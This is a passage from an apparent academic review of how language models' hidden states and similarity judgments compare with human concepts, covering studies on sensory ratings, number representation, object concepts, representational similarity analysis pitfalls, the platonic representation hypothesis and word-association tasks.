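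Later models do much better when asked directly. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of pairs of stimuli and asked for similarity ratings. They described colours, for example, with the codes that web designers use. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten answers per pair.

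| Sense | Correlation with human data | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The human data on pitch and consonants were new, so the models can't have memorised them. The figure for consonants is better than it looks, since the data from two halves of the participants correlated at only 0.46 with each other.

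Multidimensional scaling of the colour ratings produced the familiar colour wheel, on which violet lies next to red although the two are at opposite ends of the spectrum. The pitch ratings produced a helix. Pitch rises along it, and each full turn returns to the same note an octave higher, because notes an octave apart sound alike. The helix's regularity is partly an artefact, because Marjieh and colleagues averaged the similarities of all pairs separated by the same interval before drawing it. But the length of each turn is informative. It is exactly 12 semitones, or one octave, and the averaged ratings show a clear peak at that interval.

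The models' training data presumably included a good deal about octaves and colour wheels. When asked to explain its pitch ratings, GPT-4 referred to octaves and harmonic ratios. A colour code also gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so a model could calculate some of the similarities from those numbers. This doesn't undermine the paper's aim, which was to find a lower limit on how much can be learned about perception from language. But it does mean that the helix describes GPT-3's answers, and nobody in this study looked for one in its hidden states.

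### Number

Psychologists have a more specific prediction for numbers. People are slower to compare neighbouring numbers such as 5 and 6 than numbers further apart, and when the gap is the same, they are slower with large numbers than with small ones. A mental number line compressed like a logarithm explains both effects. On such a line, 1 and 2 are 0.69 apart (the natural logarithm of 2), while 8 and 9 are only 0.12 apart and therefore easier to confuse.

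In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) looked for this pattern in the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical training. They put the numbers from 1 to 9 into sentences about quantities ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparisons, sums, order, and properties such as being odd or prime. They recorded the hidden state at the number, three quarters of the way through the layers, and treated a high cosine similarity between two numbers' states as the counterpart of a slow human response.

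Cosines fell with both the distance between numbers and their ratio, almost exactly as predicted. The advantage for small numbers was less reliable. It held throughout for BERT, but in the mathematical model it appeared only in "greater than" sentences, not "smaller than" ones.

The state for "3" was different in each task, so Hu and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the nine numbers stayed the same. They used Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to fit another as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. That difference averaged about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers. This is close to what Shepard and Chipman had in mind, since the individual representations change but the relations among them remain. In the mathematical model, the direction that separates odd from even numbers was also almost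 at a right angle (88.8°) to the direction for size, so the model can represent one without changing the other.

Results for the nine single digits do not show how models represent longer numbers, however. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reviews evidence that models represent longer numbers digit by digit, with each digit at a position on a circle, and that they mix numerical distance with the distance between strings of characters. Human number lines do not mix these two distances, which can differ widely: 199 and 200 are neighbours as numbers but share no digit in the same place, while 199 and 299 differ in only one digit.

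Researchers also disagree about whether the line is logarithmic. One 2025 study found logarithmic compression in the overall arrangement of the states, while another found that probes did best when they assumed a straight line. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* argues that both are right, because any short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight, which is enough for a probe to work. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) compared the two fits for the numbers from 1 to 100 in the language components of models that also process images. In the group with the most orderly number states, the average R² was 0.95 for a logarithmic curve and 0.73 for a straight line. In the other group, neither fitted well (0.43 and 0.34).

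### Everyday objects

Unlike pitch or number, most concepts have no agreed scale, so researchers compare models with large collections of human judgments. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied hidden states for the objects in THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts. Words can be ambiguous, so they gave Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, descriptions of the objects instead. For example, they gave it "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and took the hidden state from which it predicted "moon". Each prompt started with examples of other descriptions paired with the right words.

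The model gave the exact word 80% of the time with one example and 89% with 24. The arrangement of the concepts also grew closer to the arrangement after 120 examples, with the correlation rising from 0.80 to 0.97. The examples were chosen at random, so the relations between concepts seem to depend little on which other concepts the prompt mentions.

The model's states predicted human judgments fairly well. On SimLex-999, a standard set of word pairs with human similarity ratings, the rank correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for fastText. In another test, people saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. Predictions from the model's states matched their choices 52% of the time. Guessing would match 33% of the time, and disagreement among people limits any method to about 68%. The predictions were least accurate when people chose by colour or texture.

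In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open models on 128 of the THINGS objects to find out what makes some models' concepts more human-like than others. They used the models' answers rather than their hidden states, partly because there is no general way to tell which part of a model to compare across different families. Each model answered 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" An algorithm turned each model's answers into a 30-dimensional map, and Procrustes analysis compared this map with one based on 4.7 million human choices.

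Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a human-like map. Model size correlated with similarity to people (0.45) on its own but explained nothing further once the researchers controlled for other factors. Training on images predicted slightly less human-like maps. These are all correlations, as the researchers acknowledge.

The result about instruction tuning may arise because models without such training are bad at answering the question. Their choices would then be noisy and their maps poor, however good their concepts were. The study can't rule this out. Studdiford and colleagues found that similarity to people also correlated with scores on a test of following instructions (0.68), which fits this explanation. The researchers read FastText's vectors directly, so it didn't need to follow instructions, and its map was notably human-like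 even though it is far smaller than any of the 77 models.

### Do a model's concepts hang together?

If people use the same concepts for everything, different tasks should reveal the same geometry. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They had three kinds of human data: features that Dutch-speaking Belgian students had listed for each item, judgments by Americans about which of two items was more like a third, and other Americans' direct ratings of how similar two items were. They then gave GPT-3 the same three tasks.

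The three human maps matched well despite the differences in language and task. Depending on the pair, one map explained 96%, 84% or 72% of the variation in the other. GPT-3's feature lists and three-way choices also agreed reasonably well (72%), but its direct ratings explained less than half of the variation in either. The direct ratings also matched the human maps poorly, explaining 14% to 51% of the variation, while its feature lists explained 78% to 89%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a language model may have no stable core of concepts, because it computes each word's representation from the surrounding text.

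The figures don't fully support such a broad conclusion. GPT-3's best agreement equals the lowest human figure, and nearly all of the incoherence comes from one task. GPT-3 may just have been bad at using a seven-point scale. Each human map also combines the answers of many people, which averages out individual noise. Since the items fall into two very different groups, a method that only separates tools from reptiles will produce high agreement, as the split between animals and vehicles did in the worked example.

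Studies of hidden states, by contrast, found more stable arrangements. Llama 3's arrangement of objects barely changed with the examples in the prompt, and the arrangement of the numbers persisted when the task changed. These studies used different models and different concepts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of the incoherence may arise as a model turns its hidden states into answers. Researchers could only partly recover hidden states from models' choices in a word task, which is consistent with this explanation.

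### The senses and the body

The meanings of some words involve the senses or the body, as "flower" involves a smell and "kick" a leg movement. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this sensory and motor meaning a model picks up. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that thousands of people had already used. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete the word is, six covered the senses, and five covered movements of parts of the body.

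For each scale and model, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They found no such shortfall in 16 of 28 cases for the general scales, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the cases without a shortfall on the senses and movement.

They also ran an RSA within each group of scales, because looking at one scale at a time can mislead. Pasta and roses may both score high on smell, but pasta is much more like noodles when taste and appearance also count. In the two OpenAI models, agreement was lowest for movement and only very slightly lower for the senses than for the general scales. In the two Google models, agreement was about equally low for movement and the senses.

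GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, and their advantage over GPT-3.5 and PaLM was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision. Xu, Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images helps, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and in the study of six senses its improvement was no greater for colour (0.15) than for pitch (0.16). Among the 77 open models, training on images was associated with maps slightly less like people's.

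Models that rate words as people do on general scales don't necessarily have human-like abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list properties of abstract concepts in their own words, using 21 models that were either current-generation or open. It reports a large and consistent gap between models and people in how they tie abstract concepts to experience. For example, a model may rate "justice" as a pleasant word, as people do, but describe the concept differently.

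### Tversky's objection

Maps and cosines both treat similarity as a kind of distance. The distance from A to B is the same as from B to A, and the direct route from A to C is never longer than a detour through B. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human similarity judgments break both rules. His participants judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Against the second rule, he noted that Jamaica resembled Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union in its politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had almost nothing in common.

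Tversky proposed to compare features instead:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The first term measures the features that a and b share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. Suppose people know of 3 features that North Korea and China share, 1 that only North Korea has, and 6 that only China has, and each feature counts as 1. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.9, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 3 − 0.1 = −0.1.

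Cosines can't reproduce this asymmetry, since the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order. They also obey a version of the triangle inequality. If the vectors for Jamaica and Cuba are 30° apart, and those for Cuba and the Soviet Union are also 30° apart, then those for Jamaica and the Soviet Union are at most 60° apart, so their cosine is at least 0.5.

Researchers often remove the evidence of asymmetry before they compare people with models. In the study of six senses, the human data on loudness and taste record how often people mistook one stimulus for another. Suppose they mistake x for y 20% of the time and y for x only 5% of the time, and recognise each correctly 80% of the time. The standard formula multiplies the two error rates, divides by the product of the two success rates and takes the square root, which gives 0.125 for both directions. A model can match that number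 without sharing people's asymmetry.

Tversky also found that similarity depends on the alternatives. When people had to say which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most like Austria, more chose Sweden than Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, most chose Hungary. A single fixed map can't explain this change, but a language model's states vary with context. Its states for "Cuba" differ between a text about islands and a text about communism. Distances could therefore obey the rules within each context while judgments that draw on several contexts break them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues took a step toward context-specific comparisons by using hidden states to place concepts on one feature at a time, such as animals by speed and then by size. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The objection is serious if a model's concepts are reduced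 to one table of cosines, but less serious for the view that similarity depends on relations between internal states.

### Layer, prompt and metric

Testing many layers gives a researcher many chances to find a high correlation. When Abdou's team gave BERT colour words on their own, the best layer had a correlation of 0.16 with colour space, but the average over all layers was 0.01. Reporting the best layer overstates the match unless the researcher chose it beforehand or on other data. The study of numbers largely avoided this problem by using one depth throughout and checking that the middle and late layers gave similar results.

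The wording of a prompt also affects how closely models' ratings match people's. In the study of figurative language, agreement generally rose when the instructions also told the models to stay between 1 and 10 and to justify each rating in a sentence. The models were not retrained, so the difference came from the instructions.

The result also depends on the choice of measure. In the worked example, the same twelve numbers give an ordinary correlation of 0.94, a Spearman rank correlation of 0.74 and a Kendall's τ of 0.64. With cosines, one large entry can outweigh all the others, even if that entry has nothing to do with meaning. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0, but if both gain a third entry of 20, the cosine rises to 0.94. Shah and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee in advance that a given measure corresponds to anything psychological. They add that results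 can depend on whether a category such as "bird" is represented by the state for its name or by an average over robins, penguins and so on.

### What a high correlation says about conceptual role

A high correlation over many varied items is evidence that a model groups and separates things much as people do. Grouping things this way is part of a conceptual role, and a model is unlikely to do it by accident. Xu, Zhang and colleagues present their results as support for Piantadosi and Hill's argument that predicting text could lead a model to the right relations between concepts. For objects and numbers, the hidden states contain many of those relations.

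But similarities alone don't determine which concept is which. In the worked example, swapping dog with car and cat with bus leaves every human rating the same, so the ratings can't distinguish the animals from the vehicles. RSA avoids this problem only because the researcher specifies which items correspond in the two systems, as Laakso and Cottrell did for their colour networks.

Similarity also leaves out inference, which is central to traditional conceptual role theory. *Second order isomorphism*, a reinterpretation of Shepard and Chipman's idea, attributes this omission to a common reading of the idea that treats representations as static, and proposes giving representations and their relations an active role. For a language model, that would mean finding out how the state for "dog" affects later states. The closest evidence here is a comparison of 67 models, where models whose concepts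 were arranged more like Llama 3's did better on tests of understanding and reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.83). Larger and better-trained models tend to have both this arrangement and higher scores, so the arrangement may not cause the higher scores.

A low correlation is also inconclusive. BERT's colour states looked barely related to human colour space under RSA, but a regression recovered most of the colour coordinates from them. If Abdou's team had used only RSA, they could easily have concluded that BERT's states contained very little information about colour.

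## When similar representations hide different computations

RSA can miss information that a system's states contain, and it can also make two systems look alike when they compute different things. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied this second problem in networks small enough that they knew exactly what each one computed. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, explain what the results mean for neuroscience.

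### An easy feature and a hard one

Their main example is a small network that receives 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to report two features of them:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is 1 if the sum of four other inputs is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing any one of the four flips the feature's value, so no single input helps predict it. The other 27 inputs affect neither feature. After training, the network gave the correct value of both features for every example in a held-out test set.

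Lampinen and colleagues then examined the last hidden layer, where the network reads off both answers in the same way, as weighted sums. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in these states, and the hard one about 5%. (The variance explained is the share of the variation in the states that a regression can predict from the feature's value.)

A network can compute two features equally well but represent them very unequally. Suppose each state has two entries. The first is 3 or −3, depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on the hard one. The easy feature explains 90% of the variance, since 3² is 9 and 1² is 1. But the output layer can use the second entry as reliably as the first, if necessary by giving it a larger weight.

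### Effects on the standard methods

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of states varies most, and researchers often plot the top two. In such a plot, the states of Lampinen's network form two separate clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the plot does not show the hard feature. When the researchers kept only the top two components, the network's output was perfect for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components.

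Regression has a similar problem. A regression that predicts the network's states from those of another system could explain more than half of the variance by capturing only the easy feature.

For RSA, compare the invented network with two others that each compute only one of the features:

| The two inputs differ in | Both features | Easy only | Hard only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the hard feature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
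| the easy feature | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| both | 6.3 | 6 | 2 |

Each number is the distance between two states, and each row covers two pairs of states. The distances in the network that computes both features correlate at more than 0.99 with those in the easy-only network and at −0.44 with those in the hard-only network.

The real networks behaved much like this. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Most surprisingly, among networks trained on several features at once, those trained on hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs than like other networks trained on exactly the same features. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance made little difference.

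The high similarities are real, because both networks compute the easy feature, but they don't show that the networks compute all the same things.

### Why the hard feature takes up so little variance

One cause is the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to account for more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more.

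The other cause is that there are several ways to compute a hard feature, and they lead to different internal states. The simplest case is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can get there by combining OR with NOT AND, or by combining "X but not Y" with "Y but not X":

| X, Y | XOR | State by the first route (OR, NOT AND) | State by the second route (X but not Y, Y but not X) |
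| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first route gives the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 the same state, but keeps 0, 0 and 1, 1 apart. The second route does the opposite. Each discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation can turn one set of states into the other. Both networks always give the right answer, yet the correlation between the distances among their states is −0.79. This doesn't happen with an easy feature, because a linear transformation can turn any natural way of representing it into any other.

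A network may devote a lot of variance to the intermediate steps in computing the hard feature and little to the feature itself. To allow for this, Lampinen's team measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs. The gap disappeared under this measure, but only if the network had also learned the hard feature first.

### Larger and more realistic networks

The team found similar biases in transformers, which also represented a feature more strongly if they had to report it earlier in their output. There were exceptions, such as one kind of image network that represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. All of these networks were trained on artificial tasks, so it is unclear how far the results apply to large language models.

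Variance can be even more concentrated in a language model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analysed Pythia-160M, a small open model, and found that one direction out of hundreds accounted for about 93% of the variance in several middle layers. In untrained copies of the model, the top direction accounted for about 4% or 5%. In those middle layers of the trained model, about 93% of the squared distance between two states therefore comes, on average, from a single direction.

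*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) compared the directions of greatest variance in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with those that a different analysis had identified as functionally important. It found that the two sets were 96% different. The study covered only two models and one collection of text, but it suggests that the problem isn't confined to toy networks.

### Hidden states in the shape of an elephant

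Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked how much a network's hidden states can vary while its function stays the same. They found an exact answer for two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input x by one set of weights to get the hidden state, and multiply that by another set to get the output:

y = W₂W₁x

If a matrix Q has an inverse, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden state to QW₁x but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. For example, if Q stretches one direction a hundredfold, the next layer shrinks it again, so the distances between hidden states change but the output doesn't. Two networks can also have identical hidden states and compute different functions, because W₂ can differ between them.

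To show how much hidden states can vary without changing a network's output, Braun and colleagues built a network that placed items correctly in a hierarchy while its hidden states, when plotted, formed the shape of an elephant. They then took a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden states for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its answers to any of the training images.

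Ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary hidden representations, so something must limit which ones a network learns. Braun and colleagues proved that, in their linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights is enough to do this, while good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs are not. Suppose a network with one hidden number has to pass on an input of 1 unchanged. It could multiply by 10 and then by 0.1, or by 1 both times. The expected squared error from small random changes in the weights is proportional to the square of the hidden number plus the square of the second weight. This sum is 100.01 if the network multiplies by 10 and then by 0.1, but only 2 if it multiplies by 1 both times. In a larger network, making the corresponding sum as small as possible determines all the similarities between hidden states.

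Training methods that favour small weights may have a similar effect, which would help explain why RSA often gives sensible results. But unless researchers have reason to think both systems are constrained in this way, a high or low correlation is weak evidence about whether the two compute the same function.

### Computing with encrypted states

Homomorphic encryption lets you compute on data without decrypting it. In a small-scale version of one such scheme, which Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010, the secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, you add a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. A 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, or 1 + 4 + 404 = 409. To decrypt, you divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0).

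Someone without the key can still do logic with these numbers. The sum of 714 and 409 is 1,123, which leaves a remainder of 12. That is even, so it stands for 0, the correct answer for 1 XOR 1. Their product is 292,026, which leaves a remainder of 35 and so stands for 1, the correct answer for 1 AND 1. With these two operations and a supply of encrypted 1s, you can carry out any logical computation. (Real schemes use enormous keys and need extra steps to keep the remainders from growing too large.)

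The distance between 714 and 409 can't be used to work out what they stand for, and a simple probe would fail too. Lampinen and colleagues use this example to show that a system can compute systematically with states that its designers deliberately made unreadable. They don't suggest that brains or language models do this. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they think similar computational demands may push real systems towards simpler formats.

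### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Finding signals in a system may not explain how it works, even when every part can be observed. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, and the simulation gave the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. The "behaviours" studied were the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

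They first removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the others were essential to only one game, because they carry out simple operations, such as adding, that this game happened to need when it started and the others did not. A careless researcher might have concluded instead that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

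The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of those the researchers highlighted directly helped set it. A method related to principal component analysis found real signals, including the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But these findings did not show how the chip fetches, decodes and executes an instruction.

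Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, and that starting a game involves many operations at once. Removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers can more easily give simple, repetitive tasks to a language model than to a brain, so the study is perhaps less discouraging for research on models than for neuroscience.

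### The platonic representation hypothesis

If so many different representations can serve the same function, it is surprising that separately trained systems often end up with similar ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things, and in this comparison images and text are the shadows.

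Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, with 1 being a perfect score. Better language models had higher scores, up to 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong or weak agreement.

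"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models' representations converge. The more tasks a model must do, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. The paper also proves that certain learning methods would converge on the same similarities between events if every observation captured an event completely. It acknowledges that real observations don't, since a photograph can't convey a statement like "I believe in the freedom of speech."

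Later studies have narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity measures give higher scores to models with longer vectors, even when the states are unrelated. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match is more likely to be high by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items to estimate chance scores. For one measure that uses all distances, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For overlap between nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. As language models improve, they seem to become more similar to vision models in which items they represent as close together, but not in the distances between items.

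Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million images instead of 1,024, and the overlap between the vision models' neighbours and the language models' fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, the best match for a car may be any other car, but with millions of images to choose from, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

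The latest test is more favourable to Huh's team. Koepke and colleagues had found that the most recent language models no longer followed the upward trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) that the trend continues if the captions are accurate and informative. Across 21 language models, similarity to a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge test and at 0.73 with scores on a science test, but did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematical word problems.

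### Reality or the easiest features?

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that representations may converge because all systems learn the easiest features, which then dominate their representations whether or not those features matter most to the computation. They also consider a more optimistic explanation, that limits on what systems can learn and compute efficiently favour certain representations.

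Several results fit the easy-features explanation. Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models using only the strongest directions of variation. Agreement peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The weaker directions were similar across models trained on the same kind of data, so they were not just noise. The lack of correlation with mathematics also fits, since similarity to a vision model seems to reflect broad knowledge of the world more than the ability to work through a problem.

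None of these studies measured how easy the shared features were to learn, so the explanation remains a conjecture. It also overlaps with the platonic hypothesis, which relies on a preference for simple solutions too. But if models are converging on reality, agreement between vision and language should spread to finer details as models improve, whereas easy features alone would leave it coarse. So far, Koepke's results favour the second prediction, since longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words and stronger language models did not close the gap.

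### Which relations count?

If meaning is conceptual role, what a state means should depend on the relations between internal states that the computation uses, even if those relations involve little variance. Stretching one direction a hundredfold and shrinking it again in the next layer changes the distances between states but none of the system's inferences, so it should not change what the states mean. A conceptual role theorist should also say that an encrypted system's states mean the same as the original's, because encryption preserves every inference even though it destroys every useful distance.

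*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an old puzzle about reference. If a state occurs when a horse is nearby, but also when a cow is nearby on a dark night, does it represent horses, or horses and badly lit cows? Correlations can't settle this, so the paper recommends looking at what the system uses its states for.

Variance still matters somewhat, because it affects what a system learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the states of their networks, using a label that both features predicted equally well, and the classifiers relied more on the easy feature. If a concept's role includes its influence on future learning, then how strongly a network represents the concept is part of that role.

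Two networks that compute XOR in different ways are a harder case. They give the same answers, so they share a concept if only inputs and outputs count. But a later layer could learn to distinguish the input 0, 1 from 1, 0 using the internal states of one network and not those of the other. Piantadosi and Hill do not say how much of the computation between input and output counts as part of a concept's role.

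Lampinen's team could find the feature that explained 5% of the variance because they had chosen it themselves. Nobody knows in advance which features to look for in a language model. The team therefore recommends describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then working out which internal states are responsible for each part of it.

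## Psychological experiments as evidence about internal states

Psychologists are used to studying internal states by starting from behaviour. Researchers can run psychological experiments on an open-weight model and then compare what its answers suggest with its hidden states.

### Recovering hidden states from word choices

In *From Associations to Activations*, Louis Schiekiera and colleagues tested eight open models, each with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, on two tasks that psychologists use to study how people organise word meanings. Both tasks used the same 5,000 common English nouns.

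In the forced-choice task, a model saw a cue word and 16 other nouns, and picked the two most closely related to the cue. In the example given in the instructions, the correct picks for "dog" were "cat" and "leash", from a list that also contained "banana", "violin" and "therapy". For each cue, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and divided them into 313 lists, so that every noun appeared exactly once. In the free-association task, a model saw only the cue and wrote the first five words it associated with it, repeating this 126 times per cue. The two tasks together took over 17.5 million trials. About 15% of the first answers in the forced-choice task broke the rules, for example by naming a word that wasn't on the list, and the researchers then asked again.

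To turn the answers into a map of concepts, they treated two cues as similar if the cues led to similar answers. Suppose "dog" leads to "pet" twice and "fur" once, while "cat" leads to "pet" once and "fur" twice. The rows of counts are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. Some answers are popular whatever the cue, so the researchers first replaced each count with a weight:

weight = ln(the answer's share of responses to this cue / its share of all responses)

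If "music" makes up 10% of the responses to "violin" and 1% of all responses, its weight is ln 10, or about 2.3. Negative weights are set to zero, so a word that is no more common after "violin" than after other cues gets no weight.

The researchers also recorded each model's hidden states for the same nouns in several kinds of text, including ordinary sentences and a question about the noun's meaning. They then used RSA to compare the similarities among the hidden states with those from the answers and from some other sources. These are the averages over all models, layers and kinds of text:

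| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the model's hidden states |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The figures average over all layers, which avoids the problem of picking the best one, but they depend on the text around the noun. The correlation for forced choice was 0.46 when the hidden states came from the task's instructions and 0.35 when they came from ordinary sentences.

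Schiekiera and colleagues also ran a harder test of whether a model's answers help predict its hidden states beyond what other models already predict. They set aside 1,000 of the nouns and tried to predict how similar the model's hidden states for those nouns were to one another. FastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states together explained 56.9% of the variance. Adding the forced choices raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average, and adding the free associations raised it by 0.2. (The paper reports 58.7% with everything included, a rise of only 1.8 points, so its averages don't quite agree.) The gain varied a lot and reached 15.9 points for one version of Google's Gemma 2 with the nouns in ordinary sentences.

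The answers in these two tasks mostly reveal what many models have in common, and rather little of what is specific to one model. A researcher who wants to know how a closed model arranges common nouns might therefore do better to assume that it resembles the open ones than to run either experiment, although an experiment should add some information.

### Why forced choice worked better

Both tasks produced a little over 600 usable answers per cue, so the difference doesn't come from the amount of data. In the forced-choice task, those answers are all different words, because each noun appears only once. Two cues with unrelated picks would still share about 75 words by chance, and more closely related cues share more. In the free-association task, models mostly repeated their answers, and an average model gave about 22 different words per cue, out of the roughly 18,000 it used in total. Two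 loosely related cues will therefore often have no answer in common, which makes their similarity exactly zero, the same as for unrelated cues.

Forced choice can also record weak relations that free association would miss, because it makes a model compare words it would rarely produce on its own. Few people or models would answer "dog" with "vacation", but a model may choose "vacation" as one of its two picks if the other words on the list are even less suitable.

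Free association did nearly as well as forced choice at finding each noun's five nearest neighbours, agreeing with the hidden states on 18% of them compared with 20%. With the 200 nearest, agreement rose to 29% for forced choice but fell for free association. Free association matched the hidden states better after the researchers compressed its table of answers, which lets different but related answers count as partly the same, so some of the missing information was recoverable.

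### What the result suggests for research on people

The results offer some reassurance that answers about words reflect an underlying arrangement, but how closely they reflect it depends heavily on the task. Psychologists have collected many free associations, including English data for over 12,000 cues in the Small World of Words project. If people were like these models, researchers would learn more from each forced choice than from each free association, especially about abstract words. In the models, the advantage of forced choice was about three times as large for nouns about thinking as for nouns about food.

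But the comparison may exaggerate how poorly free association works with people. A model that answers the same question 126 times gives much the same words each time. People have had different experiences, so their answers probably vary more and overlap more between cues.

No one person could complete the forced-choice task. Each model worked through 1.565 million lists, which would take a person about three months without sleep at five seconds a list, so researchers would have to combine answers from many people. The average of the other models predicted a model's hidden states better than its own answers did. If the same is true of people, maps made from combined answers may show what people have in common but reveal little about how an individual differs.

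### Biases that a model denies

Ku and colleagues recommend association tests for closed models that have learned in training to be careful about what they say. These tests are based on studies of response times. People are quicker to confirm that a canary can sing than that a canary can fly. One explanation is that they connect singing directly with canaries but connect flying with birds in general, so confirming that a canary can fly takes an extra step.

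The Implicit Association Test applies this idea to attitudes. A person sorts words or pictures with two keys, each with two meanings. In one round the same key might stand for "Black" and "unpleasant", and in another for "Black" and "pleasant". Participants are typically much faster when "Black" shares a key with "unpleasant", and many psychologists infer from this an automatic association that people might not admit to if asked.

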